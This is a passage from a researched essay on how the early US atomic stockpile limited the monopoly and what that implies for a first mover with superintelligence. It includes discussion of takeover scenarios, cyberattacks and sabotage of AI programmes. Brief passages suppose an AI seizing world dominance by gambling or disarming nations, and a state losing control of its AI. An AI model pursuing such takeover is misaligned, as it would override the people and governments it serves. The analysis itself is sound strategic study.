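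The forecasts of Soviet output were less accurate than the forecasts of the first test. In 1948 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have at most 20 bombs in 1955 if it finished its first in 1953, or 50 if it finished in 1950. The later estimate for 1955 is 200. If Truman believed the CIA, he had little reason to hurry, and in April 1948 he approved a production plan that kept fissile material output at about its existing level. It is hard to conclude that a correct forecast would have led him to use or threaten to use the bomb, because he did neither in September 1949, when he learned of the Soviet test and the United States still had a lead of roughly 200 to one.

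### The Baruch Plan

In the first year after the war, the United States was officially trying to give up its monopoly. In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers proposed a United Nations commission on atomic energy that would answer to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members had a veto. The General Assembly unanimously approved the commission on 24 January 1946.

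The American proposal began as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. A committee under David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as technical adviser, recommended an international authority that would control the world's uranium and inspect any plant using significant amounts of it. Countries could use atomic energy for peaceful purposes but not make weapons. The committee did not expect secrecy to work for long, so its plan relied on controlling materials.

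Bernard Baruch changed the plan before presenting it in June. Under his version, the penalties for cheating would be settled in advance, no country could veto them, and the United States would give up its bombs last. Five days after the presentation, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that every country destroy its atomic weapons within three months of a treaty, with no international inspection. Each plan required the other side to take the main risk first. Truman said he would not "throw away our gun" until he was sure that others could not arm.

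The Soviet Union was building a bomb when Gromyko proposed a ban, and the Council of Ministers issued its order to copy the American bomb on 21 June, two days after his speech. The United States was also proposing a ban while it prepared to explode two bombs at Bikini.

American Foreign Relations blames Baruch for derailing the talks by attacking the veto. Wellerstein judges him less harshly, because later arms control showed that violations and inspections were the hard questions. Wellerstein doubts that any workable plan could have succeeded, since inspection would have required the Soviet Union to become far more open. By September, Oppenheimer, who deeply resented Baruch's changes, had also come to doubt that the Soviet government would accept a plan.

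Hopes for international control of atomic weapons help to explain why the United States did not press its lead in 1946, when threats would have wrecked the negotiations. They explain little after that, because by the time the country had 50 bombs, hardly anyone in the government still expected an agreement.

### Ultimatums and preventive war

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to back an offer of international control with force. In his 1946 article "The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War", he argued that the United States and Britain should press the Soviet Union to join an international government, even at the risk of war. He expected the Soviet Union to give way. He thought that if it refused, war would come sooner or later anyway, and that it was better to apply pressure while only one side had the bomb. Stopping the Soviet bomb was only part of his aim of a world government.

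In a letter to Walter Marseille in May 1948, Bertrand Russell accepted that in a war the Soviet army might overrun Western Europe, and that civilisation there might take centuries to recover. He still thought an American victory would be worth it.

John von Neumann preferred a surprise attack to an ultimatum, because a warning would give the enemy time to prepare. He did not publish the argument, and the evidence for it is mostly second-hand. The best-known remark comes from his 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine, which reported him asking why people who proposed bombing the Soviet Union tomorrow should not do it today. He reportedly said this in 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

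Some officers held similar views. In a January 1946 paper, Groves wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country that was not a firm ally make atomic weapons, and would destroy any such programme before it became a threat. In September 1950 the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

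Anderson's claim depended on the Air Force knowing where the sites were, but Harmon's committee had reported 16 months earlier that intelligence was too poor to assign any bombs to them. Without inspectors throughout the Soviet Union, the United States also could not have told whether the Soviets were complying with Russell's ultimatum. It had failed even to notice the first Soviet reactor. To keep the monopoly permanently, it would have needed the same access to every other country that might build a bomb, including Britain.

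Stalin might also have said no. In the autumn of 1946, when Russell's article reached American readers, the United States had about nine bombs and most of the people who could assemble them had left, so a refusal would have exposed the threat as empty. By the time the United States could have carried out the threat on any scale, the Soviet test was only months away.

*NSC 68*, the policy review of April 1950, called for a large military build-up because it expected the Soviet Union to have a substantial atomic stockpile by 1954. It considered preventive war but rejected it, estimating that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet leaders surrender and that their forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. It also considered such an attack morally repugnant to most Americans. Truman also rejected preventive war in a broadcast on 1 September 1950, calling it a weapon of dictators.

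The advocates were right that waiting would make the Soviet Union harder to threaten, but their case also depended on war being nearly certain if the United States waited. The two countries never fought an all-out war, although each had tens of thousands of warheads by the 1980s. That outcome does not prove the risk was small, but it is evidence against the view that war was inevitable.

### Truman and the custody of the bombs

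The decision to use the bomb rested with Truman, who disliked it. Wellerstein finds that Truman repeatedly said in private that he had ordered its use once and never wanted to do so again. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, he ordered that no further atomic attacks be made without his approval, and for almost three years the government had no policy on when it might resume them. In May 1948 the Secretary of the Army, Kenneth Royall, asked for one. He wrote that the armed forces had been assuming they would use atomic bombs in the next war, but he was not sure that this was firm policy.

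The armed forces could not have acted alone, because the AEC held the weapons. On 21 July 1948, about a month into the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, Defense Secretary Forrestal asked Truman to give the military custody of the entire stockpile. Forrestal argued that divided control could cause confusion in a surprise attack, that crews needed to handle the bombs regularly, and that the military could store them closer to where it would use them.

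At the meeting about who should keep the bombs, Truman interrupted an official who was reading a long letter aloud. The Secretary of the Air Force compared the bombs to products whose salesmen hear customers' complaints. Truman answered, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon", and said that its victims were women, children and unarmed people. Royall complained that spending 98 per cent of the atomic energy money on weapons made no sense if the country was not going to use them. Two days later Truman told his cabinet that the AEC would keep the bombs.

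Much of this account comes from the diary of Lilienthal, who was there to argue against Forrestal and may have recorded the remarks that suited him. But Truman certainly refused, and he did so during the most dangerous crisis of his presidency up to then.

Truman did not rule out using the bomb. In September 1948 he tacitly approved a policy paper, *NSC-30*, which told the military to plan for atomic war and left the decision to use the bomb to the President. *NSC-30* warned that the Soviet Union might be tempted to attack if it saw any reason to think the United States would not use the bomb. A few days later Truman told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to make such a decision, but would make it if necessary.

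Truman's restraint held during the Korean War, when the shortage of bombs had eased. In November 1950, Chinese troops were driving back the United Nations army, and the United States had about 350 bombs. Truman said at a press conference that the government had always considered using them, and the British prime minister hurried to Washington in response. Truman eventually accepted a stalemate. American Foreign Relations gives several reasons for his restraint besides his own reluctance, including British opposition and a belief that the real attack would come in Europe. One historian it cites also thinks Truman feared that the bomb would lose its value as a deterrent if he used it in Korea without decisive results.

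Truman's reluctance and military caution both discouraged the United States from pressing its lead for most of these years, so nobody can measure how much each contributed. A more aggressive president would still have faced the Soviet army in 1948, but he might have taken greater risks over Berlin or Korea. In that sense, Truman's attitude probably mattered most after the stockpile was large enough to use.

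### Bluffing with a small stockpile

A country with few bombs can still make threats if its opponent does not know how few it has. Secretary of State James Byrnes tried this, half in jest, at a reception in London in September 1945, when the United States had perhaps two bombs. He told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would "pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket" if Molotov did not stop stalling. Molotov replied with jokes of his own to show that the bomb would win no concessions, and Byrnes got none.

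The Berlin blockade was a more serious test. In the summer of 1948 the United States sent B-29s to Britain, its first such deployment of long-range bombers since the war. *American Foreign Relations* puts the force at three squadrons and says the aircraft may have been modified to carry atomic bombs, but later research indicates that they were ordinary B-29s, which could not. There were also no atomic bombs in Britain. That September military leaders were still briefing Truman on plans to build storage for them there, which would save ten days in an emergency.

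The blockade went on for about ten months after the bombers arrived. Soviet forces did not attack the airlift that supplied the city, and fear of the atomic bomb may have been one reason, but they might have held back anyway. CIA analysts argued throughout this period that Soviet moves, however menacing, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West, and Steury thinks later research has vindicated them. The episode is therefore some evidence that a small stockpile can discourage an attack, but almost none that it can force an opponent to back down.

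### What Soviet spies reported

The bluff also depended on how much Stalin knew. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb. He confessed in 1950, according to FAS's *Nuclear Weapons*. Accounts of his espionage say he also told the Soviets in 1945 that the United States was producing about 100 kilograms of uranium-235 and 20 kilograms of plutonium a month.

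The plutonium figure was close to Hanford's peak that November, enough for about three bombs a month. A Soviet analyst who assumed production had continued at this rate would have estimated that the United States had about 70 plutonium bombs by mid-1947, when it actually had 13. Fuchs left Los Alamos in 1946, before Hanford's output had fallen far. Good intelligence about the factories could therefore have made the American arsenal look much stronger than it was.

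But Pavel Sudoplatov, who ran Soviet atomic espionage at the end of the war, claimed in his memoirs that by 1948 reports from Fuchs and Donald Maclean, a British diplomat in Washington, had persuaded Moscow that the United States had too few bombs for a long war. Maclean did have access to British and American dealings over uranium ore, which would have helped with such an estimate. Historians have found serious errors in Sudoplatov's book, though, and his claim needs support from Soviet documents.

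Stalin's behaviour fits either version. He blockaded Berlin while the United States had an atomic monopoly, which suggests that he did not expect an atomic attack in response, but he did not attack the airlift. He may have known that the stockpile was small, or simply judged that Truman would not use it.

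## What the case implies for a first mover with advanced AI

The early stockpile suggests an argument that whoever first builds superintelligence would not dominate the world for long, if at all:

1. A new capability is decisive only once its owner has produced it in quantity.
2. Producing that quantity takes years.
3. Rivals advance during those years.
4. So a short lead does not bring lasting dominance.

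Many writers on AI, by contrast, believe that beyond a certain point the leader could keep or widen its advantage indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes this view.

The disagreement is partly about the lengths of three periods: the leader's head start (L), the time the leader needs to build a decisive quantity (R), and the time the follower needs, once it has the capability too, to build enough to deter the leader (F). The leader's usable lead is L + F − R. If 133 US bombs were decisive and 50 Soviet bombs were enough to deter the United States, L was about 49½ months, F about 40 and R about 44, so the usable lead was about 3 years 10 months.

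Faster production does not necessarily lengthen the usable lead, because it shortens both F and R. If both countries could make all they needed immediately, the usable lead would equal the head start. If the follower can already deter the leader by other means, as the Soviet army may have done in Europe, there is no usable lead.

### How Bostrom and Christiano use the monopoly years

Bostrom treats 1945 to 1949 as a missed chance to create a singleton, a world power that nobody can challenge. *Superintelligent takeover*, a Dialogue Review article drawn from chapter 5 of his book *Superintelligence*, describes two ways the United States could have done it. It could have built up its arsenal, threatened the Soviet Union with a first strike and carried out the threat if necessary. Or it could have used its monopoly to set up a world government with itself at the centre. The Baruch Plan was a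 milder version of the second option.

An AI in the same position might not hold back as the United States did. People dislike staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might accept the bet. Human coalitions also have to worry about internal splits, which a single AI system would not. A first strike in the 1940s would have killed enormous numbers of people, whereas a superintelligence might be able to disarm other countries without killing anyone.

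These differences matter only if the leader is strong enough to win, and the United States probably was not for most of its monopoly. Dialogue Review mentions the moral cost of bombing 20 Soviet cities, but General Harmon's committee expected that bombing 70 would not make the Soviet Union surrender. Even a ruler with no scruples and no fear of risk would have had only 13 cores in mid-1947, unless they had kept the bomb programme on a war footing after 1945. Bostrom's argument applies better to the early 1950s, when the United States had hundreds of bombs and still did not attack.

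Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed in an essay that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would be decisive but a two-year lead would not, and asked people who knew the history better to assess this. The stockpile figures support the guess about two years, since the United States had 13 cores after two years. The guess about four years is more doubtful, since even the 170 bombs of mid-1949 were probably too few to end a war.

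Christiano also thought the United States could probably have stopped the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. Commenters replied that the United States had too few bombs, that its bombers were slow, and that the locations of the Soviet atomic sites were secret. The official stockpile counts and the Harmon report support the commenters on the shortage of bombs and the secrecy of the sites.

### Copying an AI

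One commenter objected that software, unlike bombs, is quick to mass-produce, which is true of the software itself. An AI model is a set of computer files, so a company can run copies on every suitable machine it has. With enough machines for 10,000 copies, the company could get a million hours of work done in 100 hours, as much as 500 people do in a year. By contrast, the Army needed about two and a half years to train seven bomb-assembly teams.

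But each running copy needs chips, memory and electricity. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, treats computing power, data centres and energy as a physical limit on how much AI a country can use, however strong the economic incentives.

According to Sytsma, a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years. At Hanford, DuPont took 16 months from the start of construction to the first irradiated slugs, about as long as the quickest data centres take to build.

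Chips therefore limit the number of AI copies somewhat as plutonium limited the number of bombs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals to govern the chip supply much as governments control fissile material. But the United States had very little plutonium left when it tested its first bomb. A company that finishes a new AI model already has data centres full of chips running the old one, and it can switch them to the new model almost at once. An AI leader would probably start with many copies and then find it hard to add more.

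Better software would let a first mover do more with the same chips, much as composite and levitated cores let the United States make more bombs from the same plutonium. Sytsma cites an estimate that recent progress in AI software has had the same effect as doubling computing power about every six months. At that rate, a fixed set of chips could do about four times as much after a year.

Thousands of copies of an AI might design a better missile interceptor in a week, but a factory would still have to make it. The commenter's objection therefore applies to research, planning and hacking, where copying the AI removes most of the slow build-up of production, but not to weapons, robots or power stations.

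Some weapons already exist in large numbers, however. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that factories made about 16 million drones in 2025. A leader could gain some military advantage with little new production by putting better software into drones it already owned.

### How fast factories could multiply

In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI would also speed up manufacturing, because once it had solved robotics, robot factories would multiply rapidly and could turn out millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000.

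The Gulf War is a poor guide to how soon a lead becomes usable, because the coalition had already manufactured its better weapons, and its technological lead of 20 to 30 years had given it plenty of time to do so. Aschenbrenner also expected the economy to grow by tens of per cent a year. At 30 per cent, a country two years ahead of an otherwise equal rival produces only about 1.7 times as much. Most of its advantage would have to come from better weapons, and it would still need time to make them.

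Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would lead to much faster growth. AGI here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder used US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy with robot workers could reproduce itself. With the production methods of 2017, such an economy could double its output in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. It could grow this fast by putting most of its output into more factories and robots, whereas extra factories would be of little use today because there would be nobody to work in them.

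That rate applies only once the automated economy exists. Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years, because the country would start with few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. In that first stage, a rival one or two years behind would not have much less output.

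After that, Binder writes, a two-year head start would mean four times the production. More generally, if two countries follow the same path and output doubles every D years, a head start of L years makes the leader's output 2^(L/D) times the follower's:

| Head start | Output doubles every year | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| 1 year | 2 times | 16 times | about 4,100 times |
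| 2 years | 4 times | 256 times | about 17 million times |

The United States had about 60 times as many bombs as the Soviet Union in 1950 and about 10 times as many in 1953, and it did not impose its will with either advantage. A fourfold advantage looks modest beside those ratios, although the comparison is loose because they measure stockpiles of one weapon and the table measures output. A six-month lead would produce a ratio like that of 1950 only if output doubled about once a month. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers doubling times of weeks plausible at the limits of technology, but this is speculative because the machines it would require have not been built.

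Denain and Rivière, writing for the research group Epoch AI, looked at how fast people have expanded production in emergencies. During the Second World War, the United States increased its output of fighter planes 2.8-fold a year and built a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing in four years. After its early delays, the bomb programme expanded at a similar pace. The number of weapons it added to the stockpile rose 2.9-fold in fiscal 1949 and 2.1-fold in fiscal 1950.

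Denain and Rivière estimate that about 16,000 humanoid robots were produced in 2025. If demand soared at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. The main limits would be factories and the high-precision gears in the robots' joints. Drone production could expand sooner because it needs fewer specialised factories. These estimates leave out robots that build other robots and superintelligent AI that directs the expansion, so they are more useful for its start than its later stages.

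A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* suggested that advanced chips might be the hardest thing to double every year, though probably not hard enough to prevent fast growth. If so, chips would limit the number of both robots and AI copies, since each robot needs computing power to control it.

The first country to build superintelligence might not be the best at using it to produce things. Denain and Rivière report that building a new factory can take six to nine months in China but two years or more in most Western countries. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. By contrast,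 the United States in 1945 had both the bomb and far more industry than the Soviet Union.

### Whether a rival would catch up

An AI may be easier to steal than an atomic bomb. Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb, but Soviet engineers still took about as long as the Americans to get from a first reactor to a first test. A spy who copied an AI's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the finished system. The spy's country would still need enough chips to run many copies of it, just as the Soviet Union needed reactors and uranium ore.

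*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that AI companies are generally at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale. They would need the top level to keep out a powerful government making an all-out effort. Rivals can also train their models on a leading model's answers, a method called distillation. Even an announcement can help them. According to Forethought, what OpenAI published about o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, made similar systems much easier to build. The bombing of Hiroshima similarly helped Soviet scientists by proving that a bomb would work.

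Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that any single advance in AI would be decisive. The leader might overpower a country 15 steps behind but not one just a step behind. If so, theft could be worth the risk even if it didn't close the gap completely.

Spying may be too slow, however, for rivals to keep up with a leader in advanced AI. In an online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter pointed out that leaks and espionage happen at a human pace. If AI let the leader make progress 100 times faster, its secrets would not reach rivals 100 times faster. A stolen model would soon be out of date unless the thief could use it to speed up its own research. We can't settle this from the atomic case, because both countries worked at a human pace.

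A lead could also grow by itself. In the simplest version of Davidson's argument, a bigger economy grows faster, following the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. Output approaches infinity as t approaches 1/(kY₀), which happens sooner for a larger economy. If the leader starts twice as large as the follower, the follower's output has only doubled by the time the leader's becomes infinite. Real economies would meet physical limits long before that, but under this kind of growth a moderate lead keeps getting larger.

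Davidson argues that countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc, so a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter, though it might reach more than half by leading in AI. Technology also spreads through trade and copying, which Davidson finds the most convincing objection. Davidson tentatively concludes in Forethought that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself, which would include stopping its own companies from making profitable sales abroad.

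Sytsma used simulations to study when an early lead lasts. Each run followed a leader and a follower for 20 years, tracking gaps in the quality of their AI, how widely they used it and how much hardware they had. The leader began with an advantage that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. The model drew most other settings at random from wide ranges. These are the results when investment responds quickly to differences in productivity:

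| Head start | Runs in which the gap tends to close | Runs in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 6 months | 20 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 12 months | 21 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 24 months | 22 per cent | 62 per cent |

In the remaining runs the gap grew more slowly. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but had almost no effect on whether the gap tended to close, which depended on how strongly the lead reinforced itself. About 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap included an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. Even with one, reaching that gap took about ten years on average.

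These percentages depend heavily on the chosen ranges and are not forecasts. Sytsma drew the setting for self-reinforcing progress uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, and under the model's stability conditions any value above zero makes the gap grow, so the gap had to grow in about five-eighths of the runs. In more than half of the others, it tended to close. The simulations are better evidence about what would make a lead last than about how likely a lead is to last.

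The model also assumes that people stay in control of their AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion would make this less likely, because development would be faster and less cautious. The leading state might then lose control of the systems that gave it the lead. The atomic monopoly is no guide to this risk, because bombs have no goals of their own.

### Rivals that can already retaliate

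Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that superior AI would bring easy victories even to a country that had built it into its weapons, because enemies adapt. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and simple netting. Modern firepower also destroys equipment so fast that an army using AGI would need constant resupply, and the rate of resupply would limit what it could achieve. This suggests that a first mover would need large quantities of equipment throughout a war as well as at the start.

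Weisiger also expects nuclear weapons to protect the countries that have them, because the weapons are easier to hide than to find and even one successful retaliatory strike could do intolerable damage. That protection is a bigger obstacle for an AI leader than any the United States faced in 1945, when the Soviet Union had a large army but no atomic bombs. China and Russia would already have nuclear arsenals when an American company built superintelligence, and the United States would have one if a Chinese company built it first.

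In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks a large AI lead could overcome this obstacle by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. The leading country could then put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit, along with satellites to find submarines and mobile launchers. It could attack its rival's missiles first and shoot down the few that survived.

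Costs may not fall that far. Pimpale examined the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration made up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, and the rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing. Pimpale expects large savings there too. A star tracker, which satellites use to find their orientation, can cost more than $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. Even so, the leader would have to build and launch all these satellites and interceptors, which would give its rival time to notice and respond.

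The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such plans and would be hard for even superintelligence to overcome. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report this view in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* but are less confident about any forecast. They suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

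Some models of the AI race leave out production. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the first country to build AGI that serves it gains absolute domination over the other. The paper compares this with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is at least [I + (1 − π)D] / π, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of acting. If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success needs a prize of about 12, and one with a 10 per cent chance needs a prize of 910.

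The paper treats the AGI race differently because the loser cannot retaliate. That assumes AGI would let the winner disarm the loser immediately. If the winner first needed several years to build weapons, the loser would keep its nuclear arsenal during that time, and the formula for a nuclear standoff would still apply.

### Sabotage before the ramp is over

A rival might attack the leader's AI programme before the leader could use its advantage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the fear of such attacks could keep the peace, an idea they call mutual assured AI malfunction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, any country trying to build superintelligence would expect others to disrupt the project by secret sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks, so no country would try.

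The American bomb programme would have been vulnerable to sabotage while it was expanding, because all its plutonium came from Hanford. A long shutdown there would eventually have disabled the existing bombs too. A large AI project has some similar weak points, because it depends on big data centres and a few suppliers of advanced chips.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage could slow AI development but not stop it permanently, since improvements in algorithms and chips do not depend on any particular data centre. They also see a danger of war. If AI projects became very secure against hacking and sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was training a dangerous system there.

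How far a rival would go to stop a first mover is uncertain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that governments might accept a risk of nuclear war to stop another country from gaining powerful AI alone. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, though they think evidence of an intelligence explosion would make war more likely. Truman rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union even when the United States had far more bombs. But a country losing an AI race might expect its rival to dominate it permanently, a threat Truman did not face.

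Pimpale thinks sabotage would work only before the leader had trained AI capable enough to keep it ahead. Sytsma did not model sabotage but tested other ways to restrain the leader, such as restrictions on its chips and supply chains. These measures began once the leader's income was five times the follower's, in runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap. The strongest version prevented that gap in 93 per cent of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only about 12 per cent of those with one.

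### Winning without mass production

The leader might also win before its factories had produced much. Aschenbrenner argued that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of a few months could be enough, because the first superintelligent systems might shut down other countries' armed forces by hacking them. If that worked, computing power would be the only thing the leader needed in decisive quantity, and the comparison with the atomic stockpile would largely fail.

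The record of cyberattacks so far gives little support for the idea that a first mover could use them to disable a rival. Weisiger points out that Russia has not disabled Ukraine this way, despite having every reason to use its full cyber capabilities, and that hackers cannot reliably reach systems that are not connected to outside networks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise find few cyberattacks with very large effects, even in wars involving the leading cyber powers. Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack a nuclear early-warning system outright, but thinks AI might find flaws that would let an attacker confuse or delay it. The wartime record is weak evidence about superintelligence, though, because human planners with much less capable tools carried out those attacks.

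Disabling a rival's AI programme would be a more limited goal than disabling its armed forces. The United States had no practical way to disable the Soviet atomic programme in the 1940s, because it did not know where most of the sites were and could have attacked them only by starting a war. Hackers might damage an AI programme secretly by corrupting its training data or destroying its models. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. If the rival kept its engineers and chips, it could start again.

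Even a temporary setback to a rival could usefully lengthen the leader's head start. A country six months ahead that could keep disrupting its rival for three years would have nearly as much time as the United States had before the Soviet test, perhaps enough to build the factories and weapons it needed. But a nuclear-armed rival could still retaliate during that time, and if it discovered who was responsible, it might treat the attacks as the start of a war.
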